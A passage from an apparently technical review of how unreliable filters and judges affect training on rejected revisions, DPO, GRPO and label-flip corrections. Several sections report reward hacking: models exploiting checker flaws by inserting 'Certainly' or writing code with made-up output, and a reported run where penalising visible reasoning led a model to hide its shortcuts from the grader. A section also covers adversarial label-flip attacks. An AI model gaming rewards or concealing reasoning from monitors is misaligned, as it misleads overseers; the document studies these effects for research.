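| AceMath-7B-RM | +0.36 | +0.01 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 0.02 to 1.6 |

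The last column gives the weights that push the model towards good text and away from bad text at once. The push on good text is positive when λ is below a/(1 − a), and the push on bad text is negative when λ is above b/(1 − b). So the useful range is

b/(1 − b) < λ < a/(1 − a).

Since x/(1 − x) grows with x, this range exists only if *a* is larger than *b*, which means that J must be positive.

With the stricter filter, weighting acceptances and rejections equally leaves no net push towards good text, because the filter rejects half of it. A much smaller weight on rejections avoids most of this loss. In the running example, λ = 0.25 is enough to cancel the push towards bad text and lowers the push towards good text only from 0.48 to 0.45.

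Reward weighting fits the same formula with a negative λ. With pass/fail scores and a temperature of 1, a rejected revision counts 0.37 times as much as an accepted one, so λ is −0.37. The running example then gives +0.52 on good text and +0.20 on bad text. Of the methods, reward weighting does the least harm when the filter rejects good revisions, but it also trains the model the most on bad ones.

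The useful range doesn't depend on *g*, because the filter accepts four good revisions for each good one it rejects, however many there are. If the reviser improves until 900 of the 1,000 revisions in the running example are good, only 31% of the rejections are correct, but the net push on good text at λ = 1 is still +0.54. The negatives now achieve little, though. They lower the push on bad text by 0.08, from +0.02 to −0.06, and the push on good text by 0.18.

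All this assumes that pushes on similar texts cancel. An accepted plan for one smoker offsets a rejected plan for another only if the model treats the two alike. The calculation also assumes stored revisions. When the model trains on fresh samples of its own, adding the same push to every sample changes nothing on average, as with Pan and colleagues' freshly sampled rejected answers. Only the gap between the average push on a good text and on a bad one then matters:

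[a − λ(1 − a)] − [b − λ(1 − b)] = (1 + λ)(a − b) = (1 + λ)J.

This may explain why Zhu and colleagues, who trained on fresh samples, could give wrong solutions ten times the weight of right ones. If their checker had rejected 14% of right answers, the upper limit for stored texts would have been 6.1.

### How J governs reinforcement learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does in GRPO. Suppose the filter gives a reward of 1 for each acceptance and 0 for each rejection. Good answers then earn *a* on average and bad answers earn *b*. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group from both, which leaves the gap between them at J, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In the simplest case, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer, the probability *p* of a bad answer changes over training time *t* as

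dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, *p* falls towards zero however noisy the filter is, and mistakes only slow it down. If J is zero, training has no direction, and if J is negative, the model gets steadily worse.

The researchers tested this on Python programming with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 10,000 training problems. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct and reversed some of them at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

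| J | Good programs rejected | Bad programs accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction well. Training stopped after two passes through the data, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

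At a J of 0.3, false accepts did more harm than false rejects. The value of σ early in training explains this better than how quickly the last bad answers disappear, which Rad and colleagues connect with the result. Their theory predicts a faster finish when the filter makes no false rejects, but that filter did worse. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 for the filter that makes only false rejects and 0.7 for the one that makes only false accepts, because σ is small when a filter rejects almost everything. The difference is smaller with groups of only eight answers, but it goes in the same direction.

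Many developers also penalise the model for drifting from a reference model, but Rad and colleagues left this penalty out of their experiments. When it is included, the filter's mistakes affect where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and if the penalty is strong, the improvement at that point is roughly proportional to J.

Gupta and Joshi found that J also fails to predict how much noise a model can tolerate. In one study they survey, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed for 40% of questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed (J = 0.4), although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

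### Reversed pairs

For preference pairs, the relevant number is the share of reversed pairs, ρ. Suppose every pair teaches the same lesson, for instance to replace lectures with plans. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same scaling factor, so swapping the chosen and rejected texts gives exactly the opposite update. If a correct pair contributes an update *h*, the average update is

(1 − ρ)h − ρh = (1 − 2ρ)h.

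If 27% of pairs are reversed, 45% of the signal remains, because each reversed pair also cancels a correct one.

The reversed pairs gain influence as training proceeds, because DPO's scaling factor is larger for pairs that contradict the model. Let Δ be the margin by which the model favours the truly better text, measured as before against the reference model. The factor is βσ(−βΔ) for a correct pair and βσ(βΔ) for a reversed one, where σ is again the function that turns a number into a probability. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, gives the ratio between them:

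σ(βΔ)/σ(−βΔ) = e^(βΔ).

At β = 0.1 and Δ = 20, a reversed pair pushes 7.4 times as hard as a correct one. If 12% of the pairs are reversed, together they push about as hard as the other 88%, so the margin stops growing. In general, if a fraction ρ of the pairs is reversed, the margin stops growing when e^(βΔ) equals (1 − ρ)/ρ. The table applies this formula to the running example's pairs and to the two alternatives described earlier.

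| Pair | Reversed | Signal left at the start | Margin at balance, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, accepted over original | 14% | 71% | 18 |
| Running example, original over rejected | 27% | 45% | 10 |
| Stricter filter, accepted over original | 6% | 88% | 27 |
| Stricter filter, original over rejected | 44% | 12% | 2 |
| Two thresholds, original over rejected | 13% | 74% | 19 |

Random reversals therefore limit how far DPO lowers the probability of rejected texts. This isn't entirely bad, since DPO with perfect labels has no reason to stop lowering it. But the limit holds only if the model can't tell the reversed pairs from the correct ones. A large model that sees the same pairs many times may memorise the reversed ones separately, and their large factors speed this up.

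### Correcting for a known error rate

If the developer knows how many pairs are reversed, the loss can allow for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed this correction. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for the pair as labelled, L′ the loss with the two texts swapped, and ε the share of reversed pairs. The robust loss is

L_robust = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

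On average, the robust loss on noisy pairs equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. With probability 1 − ε the label is right, and L in the formula is the loss for the true order. With probability ε the label is wrong, and L and L′ trade places. When the two cases are averaged, the terms for the wrong order cancel, and the loss for the true order has a coefficient of [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

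The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the factor that scales every update, before multiplying by β. It doesn't identify the reversed pairs, so when ε is 27%, it raises the factor at the first step from 0.5 to 1.1 for correct and reversed pairs alike, and each reversed pair does more harm than it would without the correction. The method relies on the correct pairs outnumbering the reversed ones, and Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as training on clean data. For originals ranked above rejected revisions, that is about 5 times as many in the running example and about 72 times with the stricter filter. When half the pairs are reversed, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

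In one test, the researchers trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs, 40% of which they had reversed. With the robust loss, the average sentiment score was 0.99, the same as with clean labels. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, and *conservative DPO*, an older variant that adds εL′ instead of subtracting it, scored 0.83. But the researchers knew the error rate because they had created the errors. For real data, they suggest choosing ε by testing different values.

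A wrong guess has lopsided consequences. If the assumed rate is ε and the true rate is ρ, the average loss is

[(1 − ε − ρ)L + (ρ − ε)L′] / (1 − 2ε),

where L now stands for the true order. Guessing 10% when the truth is 30% gives 0.75L + 0.25L′, which is like ordinary DPO with a quarter of the pairs reversed. The correction has done only part of its job. Guessing 30% when the truth is 10% gives 1.5L − 0.5L′. This has no lower limit, so it brings back the runaway suppression that negative weights cause. An audit of 300 pairs would estimate a rate of 27% only to within about 5 points either way, so it seems safer to choose a value near the bottom of the range.

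Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, try to find the reversed pairs instead. Their method first trains a model with ordinary DPO, then gives each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A pair keeps a weight of 1 unless the model strongly favors the response labeled as worse, which lowers the weight. A pair with a weight of 0.5 has no effect, and the method treats the label of a pair with a weight of 0 as reversed. It then trains again with these weights.

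A single label limits how accurately any method can detect a reversal. If people would prefer the better text 88% of the time, even a method that knows the true preference, and starts with no idea whether the label is reversed, will misjudge 12% of such pairs. The error is higher for closer pairs. Luo and colleagues prove that their method finds the clearer reversals in a simple linear model, but only if the first round of training already points in the right direction.

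### When the mistakes are consistent

The results about J and the robust loss assume that mistakes are random, meaning that each good revision is as likely to be misjudged as any other good one, and each bad revision as any other bad one. Some of a judge's mistakes are close to random, like the changing verdicts late in Refine-n-Judge's chains. But a judge that mistakes evasion for tact will repeat the mistake however often the developer asks. Using a panel of judges may not help much either, since one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that the verdicts of nine leading judges together provided about as much information as those of two independent judges.

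Suppose the running example's filter is biased against short answers. Half of the good revisions and half of the bad ones are short. The filter accepts all the long good revisions but only 60% of the short good ones, and it accepts 40% of the long bad revisions and none of the short bad ones. It still accepts 80% of good revisions and 20% of bad ones overall, so its J and error counts are the same as before.

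| Group of revisions | Good | Long, random errors | Long, biased filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Accepted | 86% | 50% | 68% |
| Rejected | 27% | 50% | 27% |

A perfect filter would accept only good revisions and reject only bad ones, a difference of 100 points in quality. Random mistakes shrink that difference to 58 points and add no difference in length. The biased filter has the same 58-point difference in quality plus a 41-point difference in length. If quality and length are perpendicular directions on the same scale, this bias turns the update from pairing accepted with rejected revisions about 35 degrees toward length. Lin describes this effect in general terms, as errors that rotate the update instead of only shrinking it.

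Hard filtering turns the training step toward length by the same angle. Accepted revisions are 26 points more often good and 18 points more often long than the whole batch, the same ratio as the 58- and 41-point gaps between accepted and rejected revisions. The ratios match because the batch is a mixture of the two groups, so its average always lies on the line between theirs. Adding the rejected revisions makes the step 2.3 times as long without changing its direction, which increases the quality signal and the length bias by the same factor.

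In a single round, hard filtering stops changing the model once it writes like the accepted revisions, 68% of which are long, because the loss can't fall any further. DPO has no such stopping point, as Geng and colleagues' heading pairs showed. But hard filtering loses this advantage over repeated rounds. If each new model reproduces the previous round's accepted revisions exactly, and the same filter judges its output, the share of long revisions rises from 50% to 68%, then 75%, then 83%, and eventually to 100%.

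Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved a similar result for linear regression, in which a model estimates how an output depends on several inputs. In each round, the model generated data, a verifier kept only the points close enough to its own estimate, and the model trained on those. The model's estimate moved towards the verifier's, even if the verifier's was wrong. Early rounds could still improve the model's estimate, because filtering removed more random error than it added bias. A stricter verifier did not remove the bias and only brought the model to the same end point faster.

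Yi and colleagues saw early gains level off in two other settings: a generator of handwritten digits, first trained on 500 real images, and a small language model that summarised news. The digit generator improved and then plateaued with a strong verifier, but levelled off sooner or got worse with weaker ones. Neither experiment used critiques or principles, but both used hard filtering, and the drift can occur without negative examples.

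When the model keeps writing new answers during training, it can also learn to exploit the filter's mistakes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on sums of long decimals, where the right answer is certain. They deliberately added different mistakes to the checker. The table gives the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 new sums.

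| Mistake added to the checker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

Random mistakes did little harm here, although rejecting half of the right answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's score by 13.5 points. The consistent false accepts did much more harm. With "Certainly", the model mostly put the word before its ordinary working, but with "python" it wrote code and made up the output, so training rewarded a habit that produced wrong answers.

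J measured before training doesn't predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first, because the model learned to write the kind it accepted. In another test, the researchers had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both. The checker then made fewer mistakes, but the results were worse. Errors on the two sides had partly canceled out, while errors on one side probably pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

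Consistent false rejects reduced accuracy less, but they can change a model's behavior in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving at math. A filter that rejects short plans could likewise produce a model whose plans are all sound but too long.

A model trained once on stored revisions can learn only the biases that appear in the batch, so it can't discover new weaknesses in the filter this way. The danger returns if the developer samples new revisions from the trained model and filters them again.

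The corrections for random mistakes don't help here. The robust loss treats every pair alike, so it can't separate length from quality. More data doesn't help either, because the bias doesn't average out. Luo and colleagues' weights could make matters worse if the bias dominates the first round of training, since the method would then give less weight to correct labels that contradict the model. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction for reinforcement learning failed on wrong labels copied from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

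A developer who knows the bias can remove it from the pairs. In the example, comparing long revisions only with long ones and short only with short ones removes the difference in length, and the accepted revisions in both groups are still much better than the rejected ones. To find the bias, the developer has to measure the filter's mistakes separately for different kinds of revision, because the overall rates in this example are identical to those of an unbiased filter. Length is easy to measure, but people have to read the revisions a judge rejected to find out whether it mistakes evasion for tact.

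## Experiments with unreliable filters

A filter that works well on one set of prompts can do harm on another, and its accuracy on the training prompts may not predict the harm. Lin found this with models that answer questions about images. For each question, the model wrote four answers, and a verifier scored them without seeing the answer key. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected texts of a DPO pair. These were ordinary sampled answers, not revisions, but the study also tested training on the accepted answers alone, which makes it unusually useful for deciding whether an unreliable filter's rejections are worth keeping.

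### The same verifier on two sets of questions

Lin first used MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with figures. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 65.4% to 75.0% on the 500 training questions and from 65.0% to 73.0% on 300 new ones.

On MMMU, a set of university-level questions in 30 subjects, the same method raised accuracy on the training questions by an average of 3.52 points over six combinations of model and verifier, but lowered accuracy on 200 held-out questions by an average of 1.42 points. The table gives the held-out changes in percentage points. For the "confident pairs" column, Lin kept a pair only if the verifier scored its chosen answer at least 0.9 out of 1. For the last column, Lin used the answer key instead of the verifier to order the answers.

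| Model and verifier | All pairs | Confident pairs | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.8 | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.3 | +1.6 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.7 | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.5 | +2.1 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro | −4.9 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
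| Mean | −1.42 | +0.98 | +0.80 |

Training with true labels raised accuracy on the MMMU training questions by 6.67 points, but on held-out questions by only 0.80. Most of what the models learned didn't carry over to new questions, whether the labels were true or came from the verifier. Because of the verifier's mistakes, training with its labels slightly lowered held-out accuracy.

Single rows of the table are noisy. The two runs of the 8-billion-parameter model with true labels, which come from the answer key, ended 4.3 points apart. The pattern across rows is more convincing, since confident pairs beat the full set all six times. Lin found the same pattern on ScienceQA, another set of questions with images. Training on all pairs raised accuracy on the training questions by 5.1 points but lowered it by 1.2 points on 300 held-out questions. Training on confident pairs raised held-out accuracy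 by 2.3 points.

### What a high score on the chosen answer adds

For the 4-billion-parameter model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chosen answer was wrong in 59% of the 230 usable MMMU pairs. In 12% of the pairs, the rejected answer was right, so the order was reversed. In another 47%, both answers were wrong.

Many of these false accepts came from the way Lin built the pairs. The best of four answers was always chosen, but for 42% of the questions the model had written no right answer. Requiring a minimum score for the chosen answer lets the filter reject all four. This requirement left 121 pairs, in which 36% of the chosen answers were wrong and 5% of the pairs were reversed. In a single run, the gain on the training questions rose from 2.0 to 10.0 points.

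The exact threshold hardly mattered because nearly all of the verifier's scores were extreme. Only 13 of the 230 chosen answers scored between 0.50 and 0.99. A judge that grades helpfulness or tact may spread its scores more evenly, which would make the threshold matter more.

Selecting pairs by the gap between the two scores didn't work. In a wider pool of pairs for the same model and verifier, 52% of the chosen answers were right. Keeping the 40% of pairs with the highest-scoring chosen answers raised this to 87%, while keeping the 40% with the largest gaps lowered it to 47%. A likely reason is that all four answers to an easy question are right and score well, so the gap is small. The gap rule then drops the pairs with the most reliable chosen answers.

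This measure is somewhat unfair to the gap rule because it counts a pair as a success whenever the chosen answer is right, even if both answers are right and the model can learn nothing about correctness from their order. But the gap rule also did badly in training. With equal numbers of MathVista pairs, training on confident pairs raised accuracy by 10 points and training on randomly selected pairs raised it by 4, while training on large-gap pairs lowered it by 2. Developers who pair answers by a wide score gap, as the LLM-jp-4 project does, should therefore also check that the chosen answer is itself good.

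A minimum score for the chosen answer doesn't protect good rejected answers. If all four answers to a prompt are right and the one the verifier scores lowest is rejected, the pair still passes the filter, and training makes that right answer less likely. The minimum score also doesn't remove a bad answer that the verifier scores high, such as an evasive reply that a judge rates as tactful.

### The direction of the first training step

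Lin also measured how the verifier's mistakes changed the direction of training. The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if opposite. For the 8-billion-parameter model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the update from true labels on the training questions had a cosine of 0.31 with the update that would help on held-out questions. With the verifier's labels, the cosine was −0.13, so the first step pointed slightly the wrong way. Keeping only confident pairs raised the cosine to 0.22.

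From these measurements, Lin derives a sufficient condition for a helpful first step. Let A be the angle between the update from the verifier's labels and the update from true labels, and let B be the angle between the true-label updates on training and held-out questions. The angle between the verifier's update and the helpful one can't exceed A + B. The first step therefore helps whenever

A + B < 90°.

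On MathVista, the angles were about 41° and 39°, which satisfies the condition. In the MMMU example, they were about 68° and 72°. Using confident pairs lowered the first angle to 49°. The measured direction became helpful, but the sum of the two angles was still too large to guarantee this.

A helpful first step does not guarantee a better model. The same combination of model and verifier still lost 2.3 points of held-out accuracy after training on confident pairs. The calculation covers only the DPO loss at the start of training, not final accuracy. It also requires true labels, so a developer with a written principle would first need people to compare a sample of revisions.

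### With and without the rejected answers

Lin's most direct comparison uses the 4-billion-parameter model, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the held-out MMMU questions. Each result for a trained model is an average over three runs.

| Training | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.514 |
| DPO, all pairs | 0.505 |
| DPO, all pairs, true labels | 0.512 |
| Robust DPO, all pairs | 0.520 |
| DPO, each pair weighted by the chosen answer's score | 0.524 |
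| DPO, high-scoring chosen and low-scoring rejected answers | 0.527 |
| Fine-tuning on confident chosen answers | 0.531 |
| DPO, confident pairs | 0.540 |
| DPO, confident pairs, true labels | 0.548 |

Adding the rejected answers gave a score 0.9 points higher than hard filtering, which is fine-tuning on the confident chosen answers alone. On 200 questions, that is about two more right answers. If exactly one of two models is right on a tenth of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.2 points. Averaging over three runs reduces the randomness from training, but not the error from testing on the same 200 questions. The comparison therefore can't establish whether the rejected answers helped.

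The experiments don't include fine-tuning on only the chosen answers from all 230 pairs. If that run had done as badly as DPO on all pairs, the wrong chosen answers would explain the loss. If it had done much better, the rejected answers would be the more likely cause. Without it, the drop from 0.514 to 0.505 doesn't show that a filter's mistakes affect a model more directly through negatives than through positives.

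The two rows with true labels suggest that choosing the right questions mattered more than correcting the order of the answers. Correcting the labels on all pairs raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, while restricting the true-label pairs to the confident selection added another 3.6. The same noise affects these figures, but the explanation is plausible, because a pair with two wrong answers is a poor training example in either order. Robust DPO also can't repair the 47% of pairs in which both answers are wrong.

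Separate thresholds for the chosen and rejected answers did slightly worse here than a threshold on the chosen answer alone, although they seemed attractive in the running example. Lin matched the number of pairs, so requiring a low score for the rejected answer meant using a looser threshold for the chosen one. The difference of 1.3 points is again too small to show which method is better.

### Labels flipped at random

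The effect of a real verifier's mistakes is hard to separate from the effects of other properties of the data. Several researchers have therefore swapped the chosen and rejected texts in a known share of pairs in ordinary preference datasets. The best recent methods lose very little performance from these swaps, although they identify only a minority of the swapped pairs.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use the model's own DPO margin to decide how to treat each pair. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, they express the margin as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the recent average. A high z supports the label, a very low z suggests that someone has flipped it, and a z near zero suggests a tie. In a simplified version with equal starting weights, the three possibilities get weights in the proportions

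label right : label flipped : tie = e^z : e^(−z) : e^(−|z|).

The label gets 96% of the weight at z = 2, the reversed label gets 96% at z = −2, and each of the three possibilities gets a third at z = 0. The training loss combines ordinary DPO, DPO with the two texts swapped, and a term that discourages a large margin in either direction. When the weights are nearly equal, the method uses only ordinary DPO.

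The tie option matters for revisions because in many accepted-over-rejected pairs, both revisions are good or both are bad. In one test, when the researchers replaced up to 30% of a dataset with pairs whose texts had equal quality scores, the method's advantage over DPO on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. However, the method identifies individual ties only weakly. On a dataset with several human judgments per pair, the average tie weight was 0.081 when people agreed unanimously and 0.100 when most called the pair a tie.

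Measuring z from the average has a drawback. If the model agrees with a label, but less strongly than it agrees with most labels, z is negative, which counts as evidence of a flip. This may explain why the method gave 26.5% of its weight to reversed labels when the researchers had flipped only 5% of the pairs. When they had flipped 30%, reversed labels received 47.0% of the weight.

Luo and colleagues compared this method with their reliability weights on the same benchmark. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback and ran each setting three times. A reward model then compared the trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the labels before any flips. A score of 50% means the two were equally good. Robust and conservative DPO both received the true flip rate.

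| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

When 30% of the preference labels were flipped, Robust DPO recovered only about a third of the performance that DPO lost, even when given the true flip rate. PLC-DPO and the reliability weights showed no measurable loss in performance.

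Their success doesn't come mainly from finding the flipped pairs. The reliability weights flagged only 30% to 31% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones, so at most half of the flags were right. With 20% of pairs flipped, 20% of PLC-DPO's reversal weight fell on them, which is no better than chance. Luo and colleagues measured this on the finished model, and PLC-DPO may have been more accurate earlier in training. But Cho, Ahn and Yun report that in their own setup, also with 20% flipped, a flipped pair received more reversal weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

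Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped. This may be because UltraFeedback probably contains some natural mistakes, or because ordinary DPO pushes hardest on pairs that contradict the model and both methods restrain that push, whether or not the label is wrong. If the second explanation is right, the methods may be useful for training on rejected revisions even when they can't identify the false rejects. These results still don't show that training on negatives beats hard filtering, since neither study compared these methods with fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

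### Which flips a model can detect

Simulations by Luo and colleagues show why detection was so poor. The researchers used a simple linear model and flipped labels only on pairs in which one answer was clearly better. The reliability weights then flagged 95% of the flipped pairs, and 91% of the flagged pairs had been flipped. A language model's margins separate correct labels from wrong ones much less clearly, and real labeling mistakes often involve close comparisons.

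In another experiment, label flips depended on a feature of the texts unrelated to the true preference, as when a judge favours long answers. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the learned direction was about 34° from the true one with ordinary DPO, about 32° with reliability weights, and about 9° with training on the true labels. Reliability weighting corrected the strength of the learned preference more than its direction. None of the other methods compared did much better on direction.

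PLC-DPO has the same weakness because it relies on the difference between the model and its frozen reference. Cho, Ahn and Yun acknowledge that this margin may be misleading when the two share a systematic error. If the model and the judge both score evasion as tact, the model's preference will match the wrong label, and the method will leave that label unchanged.

### Removing the pairs that could do most harm

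*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels to change what the model learns. Its method reduces the weight of the pairs whose reversal would have the greatest effect, without trying to find the flipped labels.

They study a simplified policy in which a fixed list of numbers, the features, describes each answer, and training adjusts one weight per feature. Let v be the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers, and let s be the probability that the current policy assigns to the recorded preference. The gradients of the DPO loss are

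- for the pair as labelled: −β(1 − s)v;
- for the same pair with its label flipped: +βsv.

The difference is always βv, whatever the policy has learned. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage a flipped label could do, without knowing which labels are wrong. The researchers rank the pairs by the length of v and remove or downweight the top K, where K is the largest number of flips they expect.

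They tested this on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, with 30% of the labels flipped. They compared the resulting policy with one trained by DPO on the clean labels, using KL divergence, which is zero when two policies assign the same probabilities. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the greatest possible effect, removing the top K lowered the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, while giving them smaller weights instead lowered it to 0.064. The removal result is close to a best case for the defence, because it removed the same pairs that the attacker had flipped. The remaining divergence of 0.018 therefore comes mostly from discarding 30% of the data.

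The benefit was much smaller when a more realistic attacker chose flips that would move the policy towards a particular target. With a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters, the divergence was 0.130 without trimming and 0.118 with it. On three datasets, the combined methods beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were flipped, but at lower rates the loss of good data could outweigh the protection.

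For revisions, the pairs with the largest v would probably be complete rewrites, while a one-word change would have a small v. Trimming would therefore remove many of the most extensive rewrites, including the replacement of a lecture with a plan. That loss might be acceptable if someone could tamper with the labels, but trimming is a poor way to handle a judge's ordinary mistakes. The main results also come from policies built on fixed text features, not from full language models.

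### Real holes in a test suite

Researchers can use test suites for programs to study mistakes that nobody injected. A weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how much this harms reinforcement learning, and specified the main analysis before collecting the data.

One experiment used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short Python tasks. In one version, a program earned a reward if it passed the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Both versions used the same tasks, random seeds and amount of computation, and each ran five times.

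On 292 new tasks, scored with the larger test sets, the model trained with the weaker reward from the original tests finished only 0.20 points behind. The upper confidence bound on the loss was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set as the largest acceptable loss. But training improved pass rates by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 would have been between a quarter and a half of the gain.

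The false-accept rate also varied widely between tasks. Of the rewarded programs, 45.9% failed the larger test sets on the 77 training tasks with known holes in their original tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. Zhang had located the holes before training by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and checking which ones passed the original tests but failed the larger sets. The share of such programs predicted where false accepts would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

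The weaker reward showed some sign of harm on held-out tasks with the same weakness. On these 47 tasks, the model trained with it improved by 1.60 points less, compared with 0.03 points less on the rest. Zhang treats this result as exploratory. Five tasks account for 60% of the difference, and it wasn't clearly reproduced in two other model families.

Zhang's evidence suggests that training mostly left existing mistakes in place instead of teaching new ones. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and their share of the rewards didn't grow during training. In the largest group of repeated failures, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had no single trick to copy. By contrast, when Egashira and colleagues rewarded any answer containing "python", the model found a simple habit that always earned the reward. A judge of revisions could make either kind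 of error. It could misjudge scattered, unusual cases, which would resemble Zhang's wrong programs, or it could favor answers that recommend a doctor, which the model could learn to do everywhere.

Zhang used fresh samples and small models, and trained for only 400 steps. The results don't show what DPO would do with a stored collection of the same mistakes.

The method for finding where a filter's mistakes cluster is easier to apply to revision filters. If a small check before training shows that the mistakes cluster in medical questions, for example, the developer can leave out the rejected revisions for those questions and keep the rest.

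### Penalising the visible sign of a fault

A penalty can fail even when its target looks right at first. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the grader could see the model's written reasoning. The fault was reward hacking, or using a shortcut to get a high score without doing the task properly.

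During training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

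Training on rejected revisions could also teach a model to evade the judge. Suppose a judge recognises moralising by phrases such as "you should" or "think of your family". The first rejections may all be correct, because the lectures do contain those phrases. Training against them could produce a model that drops the phrases but still lectures, for instance in two neutrally worded paragraphs on lung disease. The judge would accept these, and its error rate on the original batch would not reveal the problem. Methods that look for flipped labels wouldn't help, since the original labels were correct.

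Hard filtering can also select texts that merely lack the visible sign of a flaw. But it trains the model to copy whole accepted revisions, including their useful content, whereas a penalty on the rejected text trains the model to change whatever the judge notices. Pairing the rejected lecture with a good plan reduces this risk.

### What injected and natural mistakes can establish

When researchers flip labels at random, they know which labels they changed, so they can raise the error rate step by step and measure how much each method recovers. But random flips are unrelated to the content of the answers, so a method can do well by giving less weight to every surprising label. A developer can therefore learn little from the results about a judge that makes the same mistake on every evasive reply.

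Natural mistakes have that connection, but someone has to establish the truth first. Even for programs, which a computer can run, Zhang needed four versions of the written rules to sort all 2,821 suspected false accepts. The share counted as truly wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%, as closer inspection showed that many programs had failed because of defects in the larger test sets or for other reasons unrelated to the model. A team auditing a judge of tact or evasion should expect to revise its reference labels at least as much.

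The two approaches can be combined on revisions. A developer could have people compare 1,000 revisions with their originals, then create two sets of filter verdicts with the same overall error rates, one with random mistakes and one whose mistakes are rejecting short plans and accepting long evasions. The developer would use each set to train three models for the same number of steps, one with hard filtering, one with preference pairs and one with reward weights. People would then judge the models' answers to new prompts, counting short and long answers separately. If the rejected revisions helped when mistakes were random but did harm when they were biased, the developer would know to look for the filter's biases before trying to lower its average error rate.
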